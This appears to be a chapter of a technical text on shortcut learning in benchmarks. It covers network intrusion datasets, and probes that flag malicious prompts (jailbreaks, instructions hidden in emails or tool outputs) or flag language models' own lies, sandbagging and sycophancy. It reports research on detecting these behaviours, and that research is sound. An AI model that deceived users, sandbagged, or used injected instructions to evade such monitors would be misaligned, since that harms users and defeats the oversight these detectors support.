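Near-perfect scores are also common in network intrusion detection, where researchers have many more datasets to choose from. The task is to decide whether a network connection is ordinary or part of an attack, such as a flood of requests meant to overload a website. In *Benchmarking the Benchmark*, Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann (2021) pointed out that classifiers were scoring close to 100% on recent datasets, but that no comparable results had appeared on working networks.

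Computers exchange data in packets. Most datasets group these into flows, each containing all the packets that pass between the same two addresses and ports, with the same protocol, within some period. A program then turns each flow into a row of numbers, such as its duration and average packet size. One popular program, CICFlowMeter, calculates about 80 numbers per flow. Researchers usually train classifiers on these rows and rarely look at the packets.

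### Why the benchmarks come from laboratories

Real traffic contains private information, and removing it makes the data less useful. Real traffic is also hard to label, since even experts can disagree about whether a connection is malicious, and an infected computer still sends plenty of harmless traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) surveyed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets*. Only 17% use purely real traffic for the normal class, while 71% rely entirely on traffic generated on a test network. Researchers launch the attacks on a test network themselves, so they know which computers are attacking and when.

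Scripts generate most of the traffic in these benchmarks, which makes it repetitive. Flood (2025) gives several examples in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a doctoral thesis on intrusion detection. In CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used datasets, the file-transfer traffic consists of several thousand downloads of the same text file, a copy of Wikipedia's page on encryption. The attacks that flood a web server all request the same page, so the server's replies total within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of the attack flows and in none of the normal ones. A classifier could detect the attack from the size of that page, then miss the same attack on any other page.

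Repetition also weakens the held-out test, because a random split puts near-copies of the same flow in both the training and test sets, as it does with the duplicate articles in the fake news corpus.

Layeghy and colleagues found that normal traffic in laboratory datasets also differs clearly from normal traffic on real networks. They compared nine properties, including flow duration and packet size, in three laboratory datasets and in traffic from a university and an internet provider. The two real networks resembled each other, although they served very different users, and the laboratory datasets resembled one another. A detector that learns what is normal from laboratory traffic may therefore learn patterns that don't hold on real networks.

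### Spectral input complexity

Flood and David Aspinall developed spectral input complexity (SIC), a score for how repetitive such data is. It measures input complexity, the variety of the inputs regardless of their labels, usually for one class at a time. Like the cumulative spectral gradient, it uses the eigenvalues of a graph, but the graph's nodes are features instead of classes.

1. **Embed the data.** An autoencoder compresses each flow or image into *d* numbers, called latent features. Flood uses *d* = 16.
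2. **Predict each latent feature from each other one.** Fit a simple model, such as a linear regression, and record *R*², the share of the variance it explains. Count negative values as 0, and use the lower value if the two directions differ.
3. **Turn the results into weights.** The link between features *i* and *j* has weight *w*ᵢⱼ = 1 − *R*²ᵢⱼ. It is 0 if one feature perfectly predicts the other and 1 if it doesn't help at all.
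4. **Compute the eigenvalues** of the graph's Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*, as for the cumulative spectral gradient.
5. **Add them up and normalise:**

   SIC = Σλᵢ / (*d*(*d* − 1))

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a low score means that the features are easy to predict from one another.

The eigenvalues turn out to be unnecessary. The eigenvalues of any square matrix sum to the total of its diagonal entries. For the Laplacian, those entries are the nodes' total weights, and adding them up counts every link twice, once from each end. The sum is therefore twice the total weight of the links. Since there are *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs of features, dividing by *d*(*d* − 1) gives the average weight:

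SIC = average of (1 − *R*²) over all pairs

Suppose there are three latent features, and the *R*² values for the three pairs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The weights are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the weights at the three nodes sum to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The eigenvalues are 0, about 0.43 and about 0.77, which sum to 1.2. Dividing by 3 × 2 gives 0.2, which is also the average of the three weights. The cumulative spectral gradient can't be calculated from the average weight alone, because it uses the gaps between eigenvalues, which depend on how the weight is spread over the graph.

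An average like this measures redundancy between features, which isn't quite the same as variety. Leaving aside the embedding, suppose every feature of a flow is proportional to the size of the file it carries. SIC is then 0, even if the files range evenly from a kilobyte to a gigabyte. Flood's claim that a score of zero means the inputs fall into a few tight clusters is therefore too strong.

The opposite error is possible because the score considers only pairs of features. Suppose two features record separate coin tosses and a third records whether they match. No single feature helps predict another, so SIC is 1. Yet any two features determine the third, so only four different inputs exist.

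Two checks suggest that SIC is still useful in practice. Flood made a dataset of 128 perfectly correlated features and added increasing amounts of noise, which steadily raised SIC. Flood also ranked MNIST's ten handwritten digits by SIC and by how poorly pairs of images compress together, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.952.

### Scores for attacks, web traffic and digits

Flood calculated SIC for two laboratory datasets, for traffic from an internet backbone link between Japan and the United States, and for images of digits and letters.

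| Data | SIC |
|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, eight attack classes | 0 to 0.043 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, seven attack classes | 0 to 0.066 |
| CIC-IDS2017, normal web traffic | 0.143 unencrypted, 0.284 encrypted |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, normal web traffic | 0.026 unencrypted, 0.265 encrypted |
| Backbone link, eight kinds of traffic | 0.025 to 0.257 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.229 to 0.586 |
| notMNIST, ten letters in many typefaces | 0.508 to 0.721 |

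Every attack class scores well below even the simplest MNIST digit, the 1. Flood concludes that these intrusion datasets are considerably less complex than MNIST, which is itself known for being easy. This holds for the attacks but not for all the normal traffic, since encrypted web traffic from the laboratories scores higher than both the digit 1 and anything on the backbone link.

Most of the real traffic also scores lower than most of the images, so a low score compared with MNIST doesn't show that traffic came from a laboratory. Flow statistics are partly redundant by design, since they often include the bytes sent, the bytes received and the total.

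The comparison between laboratory and backbone traffic is fairer, but the two use different features. CICFlowMeter crashed on the backbone files because of their size, so Flood used another program that calculates 41 statistics. Using different programs could explain some of the difference in scores.

A bigger dataset isn't necessarily more varied. Unencrypted web traffic has a much lower score in the 2018 dataset than in the 2017 one, even though the 2018 dataset has over 500 computers and the 2017 one has about 14. Flood traced the lower score to an unusually large number of flows with five packets in one direction and five or six in the other.

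The score also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. Flood found that ordinary training gave unstable results, so added a term that rewards correlated latent features, which lowers SIC. If this term is too strong, the embedding becomes meaningless. Flood set the term's strength separately for each dataset, at about 1% of the reconstruction error. Outliers can also distort the score. Small differences in score therefore mean little, though the settings probably don't explain a gap as large as 0.04 to 0.5.

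### Attack traffic with more variety

The repetitiveness of high-volume attacks in the two benchmarks comes largely from how people ran them, rather than from the nature of such attacks. Flood tested this by generating new ones with DetGen, a tool that runs scripted interactions between isolated virtual computers. The attacks requested pages of random sizes up to 12 megabytes at five connection speeds, which gave 125 combinations. This traffic had an SIC of 0.141, more than twice that of any attack class in the two benchmarks and in the middle of the backbone range.

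Flood then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to detect attacks from packet sizes alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.0 on one of the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and 0.681 on the new attacks mixed into backbone traffic. Flood concludes that raising input complexity also raised classification complexity.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because the normal traffic changed along with the attacks. Backbone traffic comes from many networks and probably overlaps with almost any attack in packet size. Separating the causes would take two more tests, one with the old attacks in backbone traffic and one with the new attacks in the original background. Varying the page size also directly disrupts the packet sizes, the only features this classifier could use.

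### Single features that give an attack away

SIC ignores the labels, so it can't show which feature a classifier might exploit. To find such features, Flood trained a random forest on one feature at a time and recorded the best F1 for each attack class. In the two CIC datasets, a single feature was enough for an F1 of at least 0.96 on 19 of the 26 classes with enough examples to measure. Of 12 anomaly detection datasets from other fields, most of them real data, only one had a feature that good.

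Some attacks may be easy to detect, so these scores alone don't prove that the features are shortcuts. Better evidence comes from Hulk, a tool for flooding web servers, whose attacks appear in both CIC datasets. One feature is the window size at the start of a connection, which controls how much data a computer will accept at once. In the 2018 dataset, this feature identified Hulk almost perfectly, but in the 2017 dataset, a random forest using it didn't classify a single Hulk flow correctly. Whether Flood retrained the forest or reused it, the feature had very low task complexity in one dataset and was useless in the other for detecting the same attack.

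Another dataset, UNSW-NB15, shows how such features arise. It records each packet's time-to-live, a limit on how many network devices the packet may pass through. The starting value depends on the operating system, and the attacked machines apparently ran a different mix of systems from those that received normal traffic. Time-to-live and the protocol together separate attacks from normal traffic with 98% accuracy, although neither has much to do with how the attacks work.

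Some classes don't contain what their names suggest. The password-guessing attack in the 2018 dataset targeted a closed port, so the server refused the connections. A classifier with a perfect score on this class has learned to recognise refused connections. In the denial-of-service class of a third dataset, ToN_IoT, 55% of the working flows are routine lookups of website addresses.

### Published results that depended on dataset flaws

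Flood and colleagues re-examined four published methods and found problems with the evidence for all of them.

LUCID, a neural network for detecting denial-of-service attacks, uses ten features from each of the first packets in a flow, so ten packets give it 100 numbers. Its F1 on CIC-IDS2017 was 0.997. A random forest given only three numbers per flow (two total sizes and the duration) had the same score. Most of the errors were failed connections, and once Flood removed those, the random forest made no errors. LUCID's complexity might still be useful on more varied traffic, but testing that would require a different dataset.

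AJSMA is a method for disguising attacks by altering their features, and its developers tested it on UNSW-NB15. It always fooled the neural network it was designed against, but it succeeded 79% of the time on other neural networks and 17% of the time on decision trees. Flood instead changed each attack's protocol and copied the time-to-live values of normal traffic. This fooled every model every time and required no knowledge of the model's internals.

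A third method aims to detect a new type of attack from only 100 examples by using what a network has learned about other types. On UNSW-NB15 it was 88% accurate, compared with 82% for an ordinary network. But the type was not really new, because many of its flows were practically identical to flows in other attack classes. After Flood removed these flows and some suspiciously informative features, the method was 83.5% accurate. An ordinary network that trained for longer reached 84.4%.

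The last method, CADE, is meant to detect attacks unlike any in its training data. Its developers left each flow's time in the features. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, each attack took place within a short period, so the time nearly identifies it. Flood and colleagues removed the time and also repeated the test on a version of the dataset with corrected labels and features. The table gives CADE's F1 for each attack when that attack was missing from the training data.

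| Unfamiliar attack | Original data, with time | Original data, without time | Corrected data, with time | Corrected data, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Flood describes performance as severely degraded in every setup except the original, but on the corrected data that is true only of password guessing. For the other two attacks, removing the time made no real difference on that data. Flood also says that accounting for minor artefacts can lower accuracy by over 90%, which seems to refer to the infiltration result on the uncorrected data. That drop may have occurred because the original infiltration class contained so many mislabelled flows that only the time could distinguish it.

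Flood and colleagues examined only these four papers this closely and found problems in every one, which suggests that such problems are common. In a broader review of 38 papers, nearly all appeared to use the datasets without checking the underlying traffic. The reviewers had to infer this from each paper's methods, and Flood acknowledges that it's hard to tell how often the lack of checking changed a paper's conclusions.

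### A packet count against a deep detector

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) made an even simpler comparison in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They tested Kitsune, a detector that calculates 115 features for every packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders, whose outputs go to a final autoencoder that flags anything unusual. The data was a two-hour recording of a small network with three computers and nine household devices, during which the Mirai malware infected the network.

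The baseline used one feature, the number of packets in a ten-second window. It classified a window as an attack if its count fell above or below the middle half of the counts from a stretch of clean traffic by more than 1.5 times the width of that middle half.

| Detector | AUC | Attack packets caught with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% |

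This crude rule works because the attack begins 74 minutes into the recording and greatly changes the number of packets, and all normal activity seems to stop at the same moment. A rule based only on time would therefore have separated the two classes about as well. Arp and colleagues argue that this recording can't justify Kitsune's complexity, and that a simple baseline would have revealed this at the start. They don't claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where the infection would probably make up a tiny share of the traffic, or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks.

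### Newer and corrected datasets

The number of datasets has grown quickly. Goldschmidt and Chudá found 89 datasets from 2023 or earlier, and 51 of them date from 2020 or later. Researchers have also repaired the two CIC datasets by fixing or rewriting CICFlowMeter and rerunning it on the original packets.

Correcting labels and calculations can't add variety to the traffic. Flood calculated the SIC scores on partly corrected versions of the CIC datasets, and the attacks still scored close to zero.

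Some of the newer datasets are better designed. For DAPT 2020, experienced attackers carried out multi-stage attacks, some of them stealthy, and standard anomaly detectors did poorly. Other datasets fix only some of the problems. TII-SSRC-23 was designed to be diverse and includes eight types of traffic, but only about 1,300 of its 8.7 million flows are normal. In UWF-ZeekData22, almost all the malicious traffic is scanning. Several recent datasets take their normal traffic from generators designed to test network performance. Goldschmidt and Chudá warn that this traffic is often monotonous, which makes attacks easier to spot.

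Researchers have been slower to change which datasets they use. Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 45 papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset, used in 29% of them, and most of those papers used the original version, which has known errors. Many researchers collected their own data but didn't share it, so nobody else can check how easy it is to classify.

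Training on one dataset and testing on another is a stricter test than a random split. Flood reports that typical models do much worse on this test, even when both datasets contain similar attacks. Adding training examples that follow hand-written rules about normal and malicious traffic improved accuracy across datasets by over 35%, which suggests that models trained the ordinary way had relied on features that don't transfer. Flood didn't compare these losses with SIC, so it isn't known whether the datasets with the lowest SIC scores also transfer worst.

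## Detectors of malicious prompts and of lies in language models

Small classifiers are the easiest to test on datasets they weren't trained on. Probes on a language model's activations train in minutes, so researchers have run many such tests on probes that flag malicious prompts and probes that flag the model's own lies. Both kinds often score close to 100% on data from the training source and much lower on data from other sources.

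### Training a probe on pairs

A common method for making a lie detector needs only a few hundred simple facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method.

1. Take a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Present it as the model's own reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
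3. Record the activations at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word) except the last five, and average them into a single list of numbers, *h*.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came first:

   P(deceptive) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* holds one weight per activation, and σ turns any number into a probability. The weights define a direction in activation space. Leaving out the last tokens hides whether the statement is true, so the probe must rely on how the instruction changed the model's state. The hope is that this change is an intention to deceive.

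The two halves of each pair also differ in other ways. One instruction contains the word "honest" and the other "deceptive". If the statements are all true, each one is consistent with the honest instruction but not the deceptive one, and the model assigns it a lower probability after the deceptive one. Any of these differences separates the classes perfectly. With about 200 facts there are about 400 examples, while a layer of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations, so a linear probe could fit any labels. Nothing in the training data favours the direction for lying over the others, and the early work on feature strength suggests that the probe would usually learn one of the others instead. Control tasks with random labels wouldn't reveal this problem, because the other differences are real regularities.

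In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to detect lies about one subject, such as geography, had an AUC of 1.000 on the other subjects. But every lie came from a prompt with the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than lying.

In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one set of probes for detecting malicious prompts was at least 99% accurate on four collections of such prompts, but only 18% to 37% accurate on cleaned versions that controlled for surface patterns. The paper attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on the prompts' phrasing and on particular trigger words.

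### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which, unlike cleaning a dataset, doesn't require knowing which patterns to remove. Fomin trains a probe on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), instructions hidden in emails or other data, and attempts to extract a secret. The harmless prompts include office emails and general questions. Two of the datasets were so similar that Fomin merged them for this test, leaving 17.

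A logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which puts examples from every dataset in both the training and test sets. With leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, its AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Some of this gap may come from differences in scale between the probes. The AUC of 0.912 was calculated by pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes, and the best cut-off varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But the ranking was also poor within some datasets, with an AUC as low as 0.655.

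One possible cause is that the probes recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets each prompt belonged to. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% using a more interpretable version of them, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying the dataset often reveals the label. Based on the published dataset sizes and class shares, always choosing the more common label in each dataset would be right for about 90% of all the prompts.

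The table compares this strategy with the probe's accuracy on the six datasets that have official test sets.

| Dataset | Always giving the dataset's more common label | Probe trained on this dataset and others | Probe trained only on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (office emails) | 100% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
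| Qualifire (mixed) | 60% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 70% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 63% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Recognising the dataset could explain the drops for Mosscap and Enron, but not the largest drop, for Jayavibhav, where knowing the dataset barely helps predict the label. That drop could come from cues to the label that exist only in Jayavibhav, a different definition of malicious, or attacks that the other datasets lack.

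Results from one language model don't necessarily hold for another either. The attacks in InjecAgent hide instructions in the output of software tools. The probe detected 98.9% of them from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, but none from those of the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B.

### Coefficient retention

Fomin also scored individual features by how much their weights depend on any one dataset. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, which people can often interpret. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* in a probe trained on all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out, then its retention is

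*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

Suppose there are three datasets: office emails, role-play attacks and attacks through software tools. A retention near 1 means that no single one of them is responsible for a feature's weight. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without emails | Without role-play attacks | Without tool attacks | Retention |
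|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to ignore earlier instructions | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| Email header | −1.5 | −0.15 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 0.10 |
| Command inside a tool's output | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The email header looks like a shortcut, because it counts as evidence of a harmless prompt only when the office emails are in the training data. The command inside a tool's output also has low retention, but it may be a good sign of an attack that only one dataset contains. A shortcut can also have high retention, since a formatting quirk that several datasets share would keep its weight whichever one is left out.

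Among the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama 3.1 8B, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5. The share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 features separated malicious from harmless prompts well in the full data, so a simple check of how often each feature appears in each class would have missed them.

Deleting these 14 features didn't improve transfer. The average AUC on left-out datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the features cause the poor transfer, and suggests that other features carry the same information, as other words did when Verma deleted "(Reuters)" from the news articles.

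Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points on average, but accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

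### Lies told in character

Researchers can more easily construct examples in which the suspected shortcut predicts the wrong label for lies than for malicious prompts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant.

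In this dataset, the role-play instruction alone gives away which answers are false. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same role-play instruction, so that a probe had to tell the true answer from the false one by other means. Three further tests set the truth against one other property at a time:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier turns reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more likely.
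- **Persona's belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false but needn't say so. The false answer matches the character's belief.
- **Compliance.** The false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]".

The table gives the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for a new probe and eight earlier ones, one of which appears in two versions. An AUC near 0 means that the probe almost always gives true answers higher lie scores than actual lies.

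| Training data | Each answer after its own instruction | Both after the role-play instruction | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
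| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
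| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

None of the earlier probes separated lying from all three of the other properties on this model. Compliance was the hardest to separate from lying, and only one earlier probe did so. That probe ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests, so it probably had not learned to detect lies either.

The new probe uses simple facts in a chat, as one of the earlier probes did, and adds questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For these questions, the true answer disobeys the instruction and is very unlikely. An ablation shows that this addition accounts for the rise from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance. It matters less for the role-play questions on Llama, where the AUC with both answers after the role-play instruction rose from 0.885 to 0.976. On Gemma 4 31B, the same AUC rose from 0.215 to 0.988, although the added examples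 contained no flat-earthers or physicians.

The three properties don't explain every failure. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play instruction. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.934 in that role-play case, compared with 0.900 for the new probe.

Some of the low scores may also reflect a disagreement about what a lie is. A probe for deceptive intent arguably shouldn't fire when a model openly plays a flat-earther at the user's request. von Klinski and colleagues count such answers as lies because the user sees the same false statement either way. This definition is reasonable for a safety monitor, but some probes were developed to detect something else.

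### Kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception varies too much for one probe to detect. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

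They conclude that probes detect a type of intent that the instructions set, rather than the content of the statements. But the share of variance that a factor explains depends on how much the researchers varied it. All the training sets were lists of simple facts, so differences between them could explain little of the variance. Changing an instruction from "white lie" to "concealment" also changes its wording and any shortcuts that come with it.

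Matching probes to types of deception provides better evidence. On ten test datasets, the standard pair of instructions gave a mean AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative, chosen using separate examples, gave 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. When they split a dataset in half, the probe that scored best on one half also scored best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are at least partly real.

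Natarajan and colleagues also generated a test set for each of 16 types of deception. The probe for the matching type ranked among the top three on eight of the sets, compared with about three sets expected by chance. On several sets, such as those for evasion and hoaxes, many probes did well. They acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a deceptive intent common to many types.

### Richer probes and fewer directions

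More flexible probes don't seem to detect lies better than simple ones, though they could in principle pick out a more complicated region in the space of activations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of probe on Mistral Small 24B, using honest replies and direct fabrications. They tested the probes on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that language models produced themselves. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.47. A probe that also used products of pairs of activations averaged 0.42, and one designed to separate truth from negation averaged 0.48.

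Probes trained on half of each test dataset averaged 0.93 on the other half, which suggests that the activations contain useful information. But these probes could also use shortcuts specific to each dataset.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, made the probe less flexible instead. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on two insider trading datasets and one sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) dataset. They found the top 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations varied most. Then they added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the AUC on the new dataset, while still fitting the weights on the role-playing data.

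| Components used | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen using labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

Between 8 and 15 components were enough. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help. The role-playing data therefore contained directions that transfer, but ordinary training put more weight on other directions.

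Selecting components with labels from the new dataset could also favour that dataset's own shortcuts. The method in the last row avoids this because the language model was given only training examples when it judged whether each component described a general contrast. This method recovered 78% of the possible improvement on one insider trading dataset and 25% on sandbagging. The other insider trading dataset left little room for improvement.

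### Shortcuts or several kinds of lie

These results fit two explanations. The training data may be so easy that the probe learns a shortcut, or "lying" may cover several things that a model represents differently. Neither poor transfer nor a score far below chance is enough to distinguish them.

Moustafa and colleagues found that their main probes had AUCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on a Liars' Bench dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. They conclude from these scores that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to a direct fabrication.

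In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) suggest a simpler explanation. In Llama's part of this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are. Calling every denial a lie therefore gives an AUC of 0.916 without reading any activations. A probe that treated denials as honest would score 0.084, even if Llama had no reversed representation of lying. The AUC of a standard probe on Llama also rose from 0.109 to 0.936 when they moved it from layer 20 to layer 40.

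They then held the wording constant by keeping only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, the layer 40 probe's AUC fell to 0.779, while random directions reached about 0.733. Much of the probe's original score could therefore have come from wording. The rest may reflect whether the model knows the answer, although the true and false denials still answer different questions.

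The best evidence for shortcuts comes from changing the training data without adding the kind of lie used in the test. When von Klinski and colleagues did this with their wrong-answer instructions, transfer to role-play improved. More examples about the symbols of chemical elements shouldn't have helped if the original probe had failed only because role-played falsehoods are a different concept. Yoo and Skapars' result also supports the shortcut explanation, since the same training data allowed much better transfer with fewer directions.

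The main evidence for several concepts comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). Its probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, such as empirical facts and logical inferences, but poorly to sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. On these lies, probes trained on four of the five kinds had an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 after it was trained as a chatbot. The statements were the same for both versions, so the drop must come from how the models represent them, though the representation of a shortcut could have changed as well.

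Ying and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one, and they conclude that a general direction for truth exists alongside narrower ones. The result is weaker evidence for a general direction than it seems, because every test dataset was represented in the training data. Fomin's probes also scored almost perfectly under that condition, but did worse on datasets left out of training. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction could be a combination of narrower ones.

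The similarity between two probes, measured as the correlation between their scores on the test data, reportedly explains 98% of the variance in transfer. One of the two probes was trained on that dataset and is nearly perfect on it, so a probe that agrees with it will also do well. Calculating the correlation requires labels from the new dataset, so it can't be used to predict a failure in advance.

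A more informative test is to train a probe on many kinds of lie and test it on one that was left out. Shortcuts should differ between datasets, so if all lies have something in common, training on more varied data should help a probe find it. Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset had an average AUC of 0.732 on others, while probes trained on five had an average of 0.850 on the sixth. Moustafa and colleagues found no such benefit from mixing fabrications with omissions and exaggerations, perhaps because all three came from the same collection and shared its format.

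Fomin ran a similar test on malicious prompts by leaving out every dataset of one attack type from training. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% when only one dataset was left out at a time. This drop seems to reflect a difference in concept, since a blunt request for dangerous information has little in common with an instruction hidden in an email. But accuracy on jailbreaks and hidden instructions fell by only about a point, so other datasets of the same type had hardly helped. For these attacks, the peculiarities of each dataset seem to matter more than the type of attack.

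Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. The evidence for shortcuts is stronger, because transfer improved when researchers removed some of them. Nobody has yet shown that a probe free of shortcuts still fails on a new kind of lie.

Some apparent failures of lie detectors may come from wrong labels. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that many tests use models trained to lie, and that these models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to contradict. If training a model to deny a fact also changed what it believes, its denial would be sincere, and a probe that correctly called it honest would be marked wrong.

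## Deciding what a low complexity score means and changing the dataset

A low complexity score can mean that a dataset has a shortcut or that its task is easy. To interpret the score, we need a rough idea of how hard the task should be. It's best to write this down before measuring, since almost any score can seem reasonable afterwards.

### Setting an expectation

One way to decide what score to expect is to apply the same measurement to tasks of known difficulty. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) made this kind of comparison with 19 image datasets. The best published accuracies on them ranged from 71.7% for Places205, a collection of scenes, to 99.87% for MNIST's handwritten digits. A new set of scene photographs that measured as easy as MNIST would need explaining. The reference tasks should have similar inputs and similar numbers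 of classes and examples, and should be measured with the same learner.

A threshold copied from another field is unreliable. *Systematic review and characterisation of malicious industrial network traffic datasets* (2024) found average complexity scores from 0.075 to 0.479 among industrial network traffic datasets alone. Scores also depend on factors unrelated to shortcuts, such as the number of columns. A threshold based on handwritten digits would flag most real network traffic as suspicious under Flood's input complexity score.

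People's performance can also indicate how hard a dataset is. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) flash images on a screen and measure how long people need to see each one to recognise the object. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), the time people took to label an image and how much they agreed on the label both correlated with the accuracy of people and of models. But the images that were hard for people were not always hard for models, so such measures are a better guide to a whole dataset than to single images.

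A fair comparison between people and a classifier gives both exactly the same input. If the classifier does much better, it may be using a cue that people haven't noticed, although classifiers can also be better than people at the intended task.

### Four possible results

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The easiest feature is the intended one | The task is easy | Keep the data, but don't use it to compare strong methods |
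| The easiest feature has nothing to do with the concept | The dataset has a shortcut | Test whether the classifier relies on it, then change the data |
| The classifier learns from very few examples, but nobody knows which feature it uses | Unclear | Investigate, and distrust the score until the feature is known |
| No single feature is easy, but the score is very high | A combination of features, duplicates or leakage | Test pairs of features, search for near-copies and split the data by source |

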